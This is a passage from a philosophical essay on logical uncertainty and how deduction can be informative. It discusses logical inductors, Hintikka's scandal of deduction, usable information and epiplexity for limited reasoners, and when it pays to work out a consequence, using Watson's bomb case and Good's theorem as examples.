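1. The first sets prices against a single trader. It looks for prices at which the trader's orders for day n can earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars at any world. One can picture it raising the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, until the trader abstains or the price reaches 1 or 0. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result about continuous functions, guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the program finds them by trying one list of fractions after another. Over all days the trader earns less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is one dollar.
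2. The second gives a trader a budget. It scales down any order that could take the trader's losses beyond b dollars at a plausible world.
3. The third combines all the efficiently computable traders into one. It lists them, brings in the kth on day k, and runs each with every whole-number budget b, multiplying its orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, all the losses together cannot exceed two dollars.

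Each day the program forms the combined trader's orders and sets prices that limit what those orders can earn. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and the other traders' orders can cost it at most two dollars. But the combined trader can never earn more than one dollar, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

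### What a logical inductor learns

The proof of each theorem about logical inductors describes a trader who would grow rich if the theorem were false. For example, one theorem is that the price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The limiting prices are coherent, so the price of every theorem approaches 1 and the price of every refutable sentence approaches 0. If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, the next at 25 cents, then another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total, but its holdings would grow without limit, and each share would still be worth a dollar in some plausible world.

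Garrabrant and colleagues point out that coherence in the limit is easy to achieve. A reasoner could give every sentence a credence of 0, change it to 1 when a proof appears, and eventually be right about every theorem. The more impressive results concern the credences a reasoner gives sentences before they are proved.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof establishes this for all inputs at once. Running the program on input n proves the sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2", but the run may take far more than n days. Because these sentences are all theorems and are easy to write down, the price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows, however far off its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved claims kept turning out to be correct.

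A logical inductor also learns how statements are related before it learns which are true. In the same example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for input n come to add up to 1 by day n. If a long series of groups of seven statements is easy to list, and exactly three statements in each group are true but it is hard to tell which three, the seven prices will come to add up to 3.

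The digits of π are the hardest kind of case, because they seem to follow no learnable pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that calculating the digits directly takes too long. The nth sentence states that the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7. Suppose about a tenth of the sentences are true, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite subset of them with a different proportion. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 0.1 as n grows. Once the digit is known, the price moves to 0 or 1.

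This justifies Savage's bettor in treating all ten digits as equally likely, if the digits are unpredictable to a reasoner with these resources. Mathematicians generally expect this to be true of π, but nobody has proved it. Apparent randomness can also be used to measure hidden information.

One might also hope that about 80 per cent of the sentences given a probability near 0.8 are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for sequences where the proportion of true sentences converges, but it does not always converge. For example, sentences could come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, with one unpredictable digit per block determining whether all its sentences are true or all are false. A probability of 0.5 is sensible for each sentence before its block is decided. But after a very long block of true sentences, 0.5 would look far too low, and after the next block it might look far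 too high.

### What the theory does not promise

These guarantees hold only in the long run and don't cover the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to 0 on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a bounded amount from one day of bad prices. The same is true of any finite number of bad days, so a reasoner could doubt a tautology such as Peirce's Law for a thousand years and still meet the standard.

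The theory of logical induction does not determine how confident the mathematician should be today that the number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved in 2002 that a program can decide whether a number is prime in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its number of digits. Suppose that a simple rule produces a number with n digits for each day n. A trader could run their test every day, so a logical inductor's credence that the day's number is prime must approach 1 on the days when it is and 0 on the days when it is not. But the theory does not guarantee that the credence will be close to the right value by day 1,000, whereas the mathematician can get a good credence this afternoon from the density of primes and ten quick tests.

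There is also no computable rule that gives, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. If there were, a program could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price that falls outside some margin after the day given for that margin. The first search would succeed if the sentence is a theorem, and the second would succeed otherwise, because the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is below 1. But no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic.

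Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It runs through enormous numbers of traders and possible prices, and one cannot direct it to work on a particular question. A shorter presentation of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that the way the algorithm updates its credences is not very transparent. The algorithm offers no simple rule to explain why proving a particular lemma should make someone more confident of a conjecture.

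Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who checks more and more instances of a general claim, and finds them all true, should approach certainty in the claim. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable procedure can meet this requirement while also approaching credences that are even weakly coherent and avoiding certainty about unproved statements. Logical inductors give up Gaifman's requirement. For example, suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true but unprovable in a logical inductor's theory. The inductor's credence in it will then never approach 1, however many even numbers it checks.

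The theory also makes only modest progress on the problem of old evidence. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in facts it already has, so an old fact may come to support a new idea. But it finds its ideas by running through every efficient method of prediction, which explains little about how Einstein arrived at general relativity. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing reasoners who are part of the world they reason about, still lists logical uncertainty as an open problem.

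The theory does prove that several attractive demands are compatible. A computable reasoner that meets one condition will be uncertain about logic, learn from patterns, respect connections between unproved statements and become coherent in the limit. Which reasoners meet the condition depends on which traders are allowed. Garrabrant and colleagues allow traders whose running time is bounded by any fixed power of n, but note that a stricter limit would produce a less capable inductor that needs less time.

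### From credences to choices

A person often needs to know what to do rather than what to believe. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. As with Savage's bet, standard Bayesian theory provides no guidance except to work out the digit. That is almost certainly impossible here, and taking the 0.6 seems sensible.

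Their theory concerns an agent who faces an endless series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, she chooses an option and estimates her reward. She also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. She is a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, her estimates are not on average higher than her rewards.
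2. If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate infinitely often, she must have grounds for rejecting it. She has to keep testing it by following its recommendation, and its total rewards in these tests must fall further and further below its total promises.

Suppose that at each step she can choose between receiving the value of a new remote binary digit of π and receiving a sure payment x, which varies from step to step. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. This promise is always met, so from some point on her estimates must be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If she cannot predict the digits, her tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average and its record will keep improving, so eventually her estimates must also be at least 0.49. The same holds for every promise below 0.5.

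Her estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of x and 0.5, and the first condition requires her average reward to be at least as high as her average estimate in the long run. This is possible only if she takes the sure payment when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5, with a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero.

The theory also handles a choice where logical omniscience leads to contradiction. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option here, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent who always picks the best option would know which one she was going to choose, but the other would then pay more. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent avoids the contradiction because she learns only from the rewards she receives. She gets 0 whenever she takes the second option, while the hypothesis that recommends the first and predicts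 0.5 is always right, so she learns to take the first.

This theory is also about the long run, and its agent need not bet sensibly on π at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. This is plausible, because it is unclear which other conjectures to compare it with. But it would be too pessimistic to say the same of all unproved claims, since the mathematician can defend odds of 912 to 1 on a single number.

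## In what sense is an underived consequence hidden information?

The mathematician who tests a 1,000-digit number seems to learn something from each result, but according to an influential theory of information, she learns nothing. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) identifies the information in a sentence with the possibilities it rules out. Its running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can fit four descriptions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. "The first person is a young man and the second is a young woman" rules out 60 of these and leaves four open. If all the results are equally likely, the sentence has a probability of 4/64, or 1/16. One standard measure of its information is −log₂(1/16), or 4 bits.

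"The first person is a young man" follows from that sentence and rules out 48 results, all of which the longer sentence had already ruled out. In general, the conclusion of a valid inference cannot exclude a possibility that its premises leave open. A true statement of arithmetic, such as "17 × 19 = 323", excludes no possibilities, so it carries zero information.

Hintikka called this problem the scandal of deduction. The philosopher C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems about induction a scandal of philosophy, and Hintikka thought deduction had one just as bad. De Araújo (2014), in *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity*, sets it out roughly as follows:

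1. An inference is valid exactly when its premises imply its conclusion.
2. In that case, "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is a logical truth.
3. Logical truths carry no information.
4. So valid inferences give us no information.

But people plainly learn from proofs, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel did not deny this. They explained their measure as what an "ideal" receiver, with a perfect memory and knowledge of all logic and mathematics, would learn from a sentence, and compared it to the physics of ideal gases. They allowed that "17 × 19 = 323" might carry a lot of information for some people in another sense, but did not define that sense.

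### Finding and checking

8051 is the product of two primes, and its value alone determines which two. Someone who tries dividing it by each prime in turn will find a factor on the 23rd try. But 8051 is also 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), it equals 83 × 97. A person who notices this needs only a few seconds, although she starts from the same number as the person doing the divisions.

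The factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 took much longer to find. Marin Mersenne, a French friar and mathematician, included this number in a list of supposed primes in 1644. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that it is composite, using a test that, like Miller and Rabin's, does not reveal any factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors in 1903:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

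The mathematician Eric Temple Bell wrote that Cole worked out both sides on a blackboard without a word and sat down to applause. According to Bell, Cole said finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Bell published this almost half a century after the event and liked a good story, so the details may be wrong, but the factors are easy to check.

Checking the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 takes one multiplication, which a patient person can do on paper in a few minutes. Finding them is easier if you know that every prime factor is one more than a multiple of 134, but someone who tried these candidates in order would still go through more than 1.4 million before reaching the smaller factor. The method of looking for two squares finds the factors of 8051 at the first attempt, but it would need about 369 billion attempts here because the factors are so far apart.

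A modern computer can factor Cole's number in a fraction of a second. The work needed to derive a consequence therefore depends on the reasoner's methods and equipment as well as on the premises. Nobody has published a fast method for factoring much larger numbers on ordinary computers, and nobody has proved that none exists.

### Surface information and suppositions

The philosopher Carl Hempel held in 1945 that a theorem may be psychologically new to us but never goes beyond what its axioms assert. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could recognise a logical truth just by looking at it. For formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", a truth table is such a notation. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, reply that translating a formula into this notation may take more time than anyone will have. This seems a fair reply to Hempel as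 well. Even if Cole's gain was only psychological, we still need to explain why it took so much mathematical work.

Hintikka himself distinguishes surface information from depth information. He describes the possibilities that a sentence leaves open in terms of a limited number of individuals considered together. Some of these descriptions contain contradictions that appear only when we consider more individuals. In measuring surface information, we count such a description as a possibility until we find its contradiction. We count only the consistent descriptions when we measure depth information, so it agrees with Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure. Deduction can increase surface information but not depth information.

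The sentence "every person has a parent" relates two people at a time. We have to bring in a third person to conclude from it that every person has a grandparent. Hintikka links the growth of surface information to steps like this, which introduce new individuals. We can always calculate surface information, but no mechanical procedure can calculate depth information for every sentence in the logic of "all" and "some".

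Hintikka's answer covers only part of logic. The two kinds of information coincide for formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", so his theory implies that the student learns nothing when she completes her truth table for Peirce's Law. He accepted this because a mechanical procedure exists for all such formulas. But D'Agostino and Floridi point out that such a procedure can be far too slow to use.

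D'Agostino and Floridi count an inference as informative if we cannot make it without temporarily supposing something, and they call what we suppose "virtual information". For example, say we know that an exam is on Monday or Tuesday, that Rita will miss it if it is on Monday, and that she will miss it if it is on Tuesday. We don't know the day from the premises, so to conclude that she will miss the exam, we suppose that it is on Monday, then that it isn't, and get the same result each time.

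Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is informative by this standard:

1. Suppose that p is true. A conditional with a true right side is true, so the law is true.
2. Suppose that p is false. Then p → q is true, because its left side is false. This makes (p → q) → p false, so the law has a false left side and is true.
3. Since p must be either true or false, the law is true.

The proof needs one supposition at a time, so it has depth 1. Other proofs need suppositions within suppositions. For each fixed depth k, D'Agostino and Floridi state that a program can decide what follows in a time that grows no faster than n²ᵏ⁺², where n is the total length of the premises and conclusion. Leaving aside constant factors, the bounds for a length of 100 symbols are:

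| Suppositions within one another | Bound | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | n² | 10,000 |
| 1 | n⁴ | 100 million |
| 2 | n⁶ | 1 trillion |

With no limit on depth, the system becomes the full logic of "and", "or" and "not", and the bound becomes exponential. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) presents this as a way for real reasoners to approximate the ideal one as their computing resources grow.

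Suppositions also help explain why finding an answer can be harder than checking it. We can write binary multiplication as a network of "and", "or" and "not" operations. Someone who knows both factors can then work out each digit of the product without supposing anything, but finding the factors from the product usually requires supposing some of their digits and seeing whether the rest can be made to fit.

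But the theory treats every inference of depth 0 as uninformative, no matter how many steps it takes. A person who carries out 10,000 simple steps without making a supposition may find the result as surprising as any theorem. D'Agostino and Floridi consider it an advantage that such steps can be chained together, because this makes each level a logic in its own right.

De Araújo objects that their approach depends on procedures that always give an answer, so it cannot extend to the full logic of "all" and "some". He proposes measuring how many changes a finite database needs before a statement becomes true in it, and how relevant the statements in a deduction are. But a logical truth that uses only the database's existing vocabulary is already true in it, so it needs no changes and its complexity is zero. This measure therefore also leaves out what the student learns about Peirce's Law.

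### Learning what a sentence expresses

Stalnaker keeps the idea that information rules out possibilities, but takes mathematical information to be about what sentences express. Soysal defends a version of his view in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*. On this view, all true mathematical sentences express the same proposition, which is true at every possible world. Someone who does not know that 5,801 is prime still knows this proposition, but she does not know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses it. The sentence could have meant something else, so she rules out real possibilities when she learns what it expresses.

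On this view, Cole's audience learned something about the symbols on the blackboard. But an English mathematician and a French one seem to learn the same thing from the same proof, even if they read it in different words. Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, argues that a variant of Church's objection from translation counts against any account of this kind, including Stalnaker's.

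Another difficulty is that the view can still lead to omniscience. Soysal describes a person, Ola, who knows that certain axioms express the necessary truth and that, if they do, so does every sentence derivable from them. It is a necessary truth that any given theorem is derivable from the axioms, so on this view Ola already knows that it is. It follows from what she knows that the theorem expresses the necessary truth. If her knowledge is closed under deduction, she knows this about every theorem.

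Stalnaker answers that Ola's beliefs are fragmented and that deduction brings the fragments together. Soysal accepts that beliefs can be fragmented but finds it implausible that this explains every failure to draw a conclusion. Ola might have all the relevant axioms in mind for a single task and still not see what follows. Soysal proposes that mathematical knowledge also requires the computational ability to access the information about sentences. This seems right, but it means that Ola's computational limits explain her ignorance, and the claim about sentences only describes what she is ignorant of.

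Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, follows Stalnaker in asking what the evidence against omniscience is. Credence is a theoretical term, so we do not directly observe that someone has a credence below 1 in a necessary truth. We observe a person saying that she does not know the 12th digit of π, or a customer complaining about her change when she has miscounted it. Stalnaker's view fits the remark about π well but the complaint less well, because the customer need not have had any sentence in mind.

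In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) raises the same puzzle about computers. If a program and its input imply the output, why run the program? He answers that the program and input only describe the output, and running the program turns that description into an explicit result. For example, "83 × 97" describes a number, and multiplying gives the numeral "8051".

Which form counts as explicit depends on what we want to do with it. Abramsky reports the computer scientist Yorick Wilks's suggestion that 3 × 5 = 15 can be informative in either direction, since factoring 15 is also a computation. Similarly, 8051 is the useful form when adding up a bill, but 83 × 97 is more useful for finding the number's divisors. Computation is also useful because it discards most of its input, as when a search of a large database returns one name.

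Abramsky does not regard this as a complete theory. He thinks that appealing to the difficulty of inference begs the question, because we first need to know what inference does for us. One possible answer is that it puts information into a form a reasoner can use for her next task. This would also explain what the English and French mathematicians have in common. After reading Cole's result, both can name a divisor of 2⁶⁷ − 1.

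### Information for a limited reader

Cryptography has exact definitions of "hard to find." A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A fast program can compute its output, but any fast program given the output for a random input has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. "Negligible" means the chance shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two large primes of similar size is a likely example, although nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

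A related idea is the pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one. Let G(s) be the string produced from a seed s of k bits, and let u be a string of the same length produced by tossing a coin. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every fast test D, the difference

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|

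is negligible as k grows. In other words, no fast test can tell the generator's output from coin tosses well enough to matter. Johan Håstad and three colleagues proved in a 1999 paper that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and a reader knows how the generator works but not the seed. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, so in principle the million bits contain at most 256 bits of information. The first thousand bits almost certainly determine the seed, and therefore the remaining 999,000 bits. But if the generator is good, a reader who has seen the first thousand still cannot predict the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The remaining bits are therefore new information to her, even though they follow from what she already knows.

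Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the measure itself. To find how much usable information some data X contain about an answer Y:

1. Fix a family V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use.
2. Give each prediction a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true answer.
3. Find the lowest average penalty that any method in V achieves without the data. Call this H_V(Y).
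4. Find the lowest average penalty with the data. Call this H_V(Y | X).
5. The usable information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

For example, let X be the product of two large random primes, and let Y be whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Without X, a reader can do no better than give each answer a probability of about 0.5, for a penalty of 1 bit. A reader who can factor X has a penalty of 0, so she gets 1 bit of usable information from it, while a reader who can only guess gets none. A method that was right three times out of four, and always gave its answer a probability of 0.75, would have an average penalty of 0.81 bits and so extract 0.19 bits.

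If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as the mutual information in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Processing the data can never increase their mutual information with the answer, but Xu and colleagues show that it can increase usable information. If somebody factors X and hands over the two primes, the usable information for the reader who could only guess rises from 0 to 1 bit. A calculation can therefore be informative in an exact sense even though its result was already implied.

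The measure applies to a range of cases, not to a single theorem. If we ask only about 8051, one very simple method is to print "83 and 97" whatever the data are. If V includes this method, the reader gains nothing from being given the number. It is easier to say how hard large numbers are to factor in general than to say how hidden the factors of one particular number are.

To measure usable information, we also have to choose the question in advance. Finzi and colleagues try to measure what a limited reader can learn from data when we do not know how she will use them. They describe the data in two parts, a model that has to run within a time limit and the details that the model fails to predict, and choose the description with the shortest total length. They call the information in its model the "epiplexity" of the data and the unpredictable remainder their "time-bounded entropy".

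A string that repeats "01" has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity but a great deal of time-bounded entropy, because a limited reader finds nothing to learn in it. Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to a few rules about their neighbours, produces more structure, such as small patterns called gliders that travel across the grid. A reader with unlimited computing power could apply the rules, but a limited reader can make better predictions by learning about gliders, which do not appear in the rules.

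Finzi and colleagues conclude that a deterministic calculation can create information for a limited reader, and that she may learn more structure from data than there was in the process that generated it. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules and by playing against itself. Shannon's theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity, their measure of the structure a limited reader can learn, from how a neural network's errors fall during training, so an estimate may depend on the network as well as the data.

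Most of what Cole found would not count as epiplexity. A limited reader can find no pattern to exploit in the factors of large random numbers, so they belong to the unpredictable remainder. The rule that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) is closer to what epiplexity is meant to capture, because people can reuse it on other numbers. Both the factors and the rule were once underived consequences of arithmetic, so a single quantity is unlikely to measure everything that people learn from deduction.

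### Measuring the work that remains

Two preprints from 2026 propose more direct measures. Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, define the derivation depth of a question as the amount of inference needed to answer it when a given stock of stored statements can be used without further work. The question "does 97 divide 8051?" is shallow for a database that has stored 8051 = 83 × 97 and deeper for one that has stored only the rules of arithmetic, although the rules imply the same answer.

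Qiu and colleagues relate derivation depth to conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one string when given another. Their result requires several conditions, including one to ensure that the derivations cannot be compressed much. Factoring shows why some such condition is necessary. A short program that tries every possible divisor will find the factors of any number, so the factors have low complexity given the number, even though the program may take longer than the age of the universe to run. Qiu and colleagues say that derivation depth is not a universal measure of proofs and does not in general equal their length or the time needed to find them. They propose it for answering questions from databases, and it would need further work before it could be used to measure how deeply hidden an arbitrary theorem is.

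One of the three, Jianfeng Xu (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Theory for Deductive Sources under Closure Fidelity*, asks how much a sender has to transmit to a receiver who can make inferences. Suppose that a sender transmits a long series of reports, each chosen at random from these:

- Ann is taller than Bob.
- Bob is taller than Carl.
- Ann is taller than Carl.

The sender needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per report on average, to identify each report exactly. But the last statement follows from the other two, so it doesn't have to arrive correctly if the receiver can make this inference and only needs to end up with the same consequences. By Xu's formula, the average then falls to 2/3 of a bit, because only the other two statements matter, they make up two-thirds of the reports, and it takes one bit to tell them apart. For a receiver who can make no inferences, the average remains 1.58 bits.

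The same statement is therefore redundant for one receiver and informative for another, and the difference can be quantified. However, Xu assumes a finite set of statements and a procedure that always determines what follows from what. Neither assumption holds for arithmetic as a whole. His receivers also differ in how many rounds of inference they can carry out, whereas Cole's difficulty was knowing which of many possible calculations would succeed.

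### How do hidden facts differ?

A person can find the factors of 8051 by reasoning alone, but to learn what a face-down playing card is, she has to look at it or hear from someone who has. Someone who wants to keep the card secret can withhold the evidence, whereas someone who has published a number can keep its factors secret only as long as nobody else works them out. Widely used codes rely on factoring requiring too much computation to be practical.

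The two cases also differ in the alternatives she rules out. Before she turns the card over, she may think that it is the queen of hearts or the two of clubs. Each could have been true, and seeing the card rules out all but one. If she thought that 8051 might be prime, her discovery shows that this alternative was never coherent. It was only personally possible for her, because she had not yet ruled it out. We can say what she would have seen if the card had been the two of clubs, but we can't similarly say what she would have found if 8051 had been prime.

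This difference matters to a theory of what information is about, but much less to someone who has to bet before she can do the calculation. The reader of the pseudorandom string should treat both values of the next bit as equally likely, just as Savage's bettor should treat the possible values of the digit of π.

Discoveries also spread differently. If a friend looks at the card and reports that it is a queen, she has to trust him or look for herself. Cole's audience did not have to trust Cole, because anyone could repeat the multiplication. Some consequences are harder to check. A person who claims that a long formula is true in every row of its truth table may have no short proof, and a sceptic may have to repeat much of the work.

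Finally, thinking faster would help a reasoner find a number's factors, but not identify a face-down card. A consequence is hidden only from reasoners with certain methods, and it may stop being hidden when someone builds a better computer or notices a pair of squares. In ordinary life the two kinds of ignorance often occur together. A doctor may not realise that two drugs are dangerous in combination because she has never read one of the relevant findings, or because she knows both but has never put them together, and thinking harder will help her only in the second case.

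## When is it worth working out a consequence?

Elga and Rayo devised a case in which Professor Moriarty threatens to set off a bomb unless Dr Watson gives the right answer to a logic problem by noon. Watson has never thought about the problem, experienced logicians take hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. He then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Elga and Rayo think it is plainly rational for Watson to look at the note. Standard Bayesian theory implies that looking is irrational, because the answer is a logical truth and Watson should be certain of it from the start. Looking would therefore take a little effort and gain him nothing.

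Suppose instead that the problem has two possible answers and Watson thinks them equally likely. If he guesses, he has an even chance of being blown up, but a glance at the note would remove almost all of the danger. He could get the same information by solving the problem himself, but that would take hours he does not have. Whether he should try to learn a consequence therefore depends on how useful the knowledge is to him and how much time or effort it takes to get.

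### The value of free information

In 1967 I. J. Good published a short proof that a person never expects to do worse by learning something free of charge before she chooses. Savage had already shown this in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as well as to an unpublished note by Ramsey that was already well known. The proof compares choosing now with first learning the answer to some question:

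1. If she chooses now, she works out the average value of each option across the possible answers, weighted by her credences in them, and takes the option with the highest average.
2. If she learns the answer first, she can take whichever option is best given that answer. Her expected value is the average of these best values, with the same weights.
3. Given any particular answer, the best option is at least as good as the one she would have taken in step 1.
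4. So the average in step 2 is at least as high as the average in step 1. It is higher if she thinks there is some chance of an answer that would make her switch to a better option.

In symbols, let P(E) be her credence in answer E and U(A | E) the expected utility of option A once she has learned E. Then

max over A of Σ P(E) × U(A | E) ≤ Σ P(E) × (max over A of U(A | E)).

Hacking applied the same reasoning to logical facts, which are seldom free. In his example, betting without calculation is worth 80 cents, calculating before deciding is worth $2.40 before costs, and each inference costs 25 cents. These figures fit, for instance, a bet that wins $4 if a statement is true and loses $4 if it is false, offered to someone with a credence of 0.6 in the statement:

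| | Statement true (0.6) | Statement false (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | +$4 | −$4 | $0.80 |
| Refuse the bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, then choose | +$4 | $0 | $2.40 |

Calculating raises the expected value by $1.60. If it takes six inferences, they cost $1.50 and she comes out 10 cents ahead. Seven would cost $1.75, so she would do better to bet without calculating.

Besides the absence of costs, Good's proof assumes that the person revises her credences by conditionalization and then chooses the best option. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes cases where the conclusion fails even if she does both. Someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense should not read a plot summary first, since knowing the villain would spoil the novel. One could call the lost suspense a cost, but the proof as stated does not include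 it.

In another of his cases, a reliable predictor puts $2 in a white box if she expects a man not to check whether it is raining, and $1 in a black box if she expects him to check. The man thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he does not check, he will take the white box, which he expects to pay $1. If he checks, he will conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box. Before checking, he expects that box to pay only 50 cents. This assumes that he judges his choices only by what they would cause. Checking is bad for him because it tells him something about himself as well as about the weather. Neither problem affects Watson, since the note will not spoil anything he values and his looking at it is no evidence of which answer is right.

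People also make mistakes when they calculate, so they may remain uncertain of the result. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to uncertain information, provided that the person revises her credences by the rule Jeffrey devised for such cases.

### Blaming people for not thinking

Pettigrew applies the theorem to logic by replacing the logically possible worlds with the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out. The theorem then supports the rule he takes from Hacking, that she ought to calculate whenever the expected gain is greater than what she gives up by calculating. If she does not, we can criticise her for failing to think, even if her credences fit everything she has worked out so far.

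A doctor should work out whether two drugs are safe together if it takes her six simple steps, since that takes a minute and could save a patient's life. Hardly anyone has to work through a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because doing so would take years of study and few people have any decision that depends on it.

However, the rule measures the gain by the person's own credences. For the $4 bet, the results are:

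| Credence in the statement | Value without calculating | Value with free calculation | Most inferences worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0 | $0.80 | 3 |
| 0.6 | $0.80 | $2.40 | 6 |
| 0.9 | $3.20 | $3.60 | 1 |
| 0.99 | $3.92 | $3.96 | 0 |

A person who is almost sure of the answer has almost no reason to check it, even if her confidence has no basis. A doctor who thinks there is one chance in a billion that the drugs interact may not have to spend even a minute on the question. Pettigrew's other norm does not rule out such confidence, because it allows her any credence in a statement whose connections with her other beliefs she has not worked out. His answer to the charge of laziness therefore works only for people who realise that they might be wrong.

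Pettigrew also proves a version of the theorem for accuracy, which applies when no practical decision is at stake. The student with a credence of 0.6 in Peirce's Law expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if she keeps that credence. If she completes the truth table and becomes certain of the right answer, her penalty will be 0. To decide whether this is worth ten minutes of her time, she needs an exchange rate between accuracy and effort, and Pettigrew does not propose one. A single rate for all statements would be a bad idea, because it would give her as much reason to improve her accuracy about a triviality as about an important theorem.

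### Deciding whether to think

Hacking's bettor has to estimate her credence, the stakes and the length of the calculation before she can tell whether to calculate. Making these estimates also takes effort, which may be more than a small bet is worth. If she first asks whether the estimates are worth making, she has another question to think about, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, includes this regress among the paradoxes that arise when theories of rational choice take account of people's cognitive limits.

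The regress also troubles economists, who often model people with limited reasoning by assuming that they choose the best procedure for making a decision. This seems inconsistent, since finding the best procedure may be harder than making the decision. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, replies that one can continue the regress through infinitely many levels and beyond. This produces a model of how a person sees all her options, including every way of improving her view of them, and in this model she must choose the option that seems best to her. Lipman's reply defends the economists' assumption as consistent, but a person could not follow it as advice, because she cannot work through infinitely many levels.

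Elga and Rayo accept that at some point a person has to pick an option without weighing the time and effort that went into choosing it. They reduce the difficulty by treating expected utility as a standard that a theorist applies from outside. Watson meets the standard if he makes the right choice, whether or not he has multiplied any probabilities. Similarly, a cricketer can run to the right place to catch a ball without solving the equations for its flight.

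This stops the regress for someone judging Watson's decision, but gives Watson himself little guidance. He might rely on a habit, such as checking any sum involving more than a week's wages. He can spend an hour choosing a good habit and use it for years, so it takes little time per decision. The habit will sometimes lead him to check a sum that was not worth checking, but assessing each case might have taken him longer.

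### Consequences nobody has formulated

Hacking's calculation starts from a credence in a particular statement. A doctor who has never wondered whether two drugs interact may have no such credence, so she has nothing to put into the calculation.

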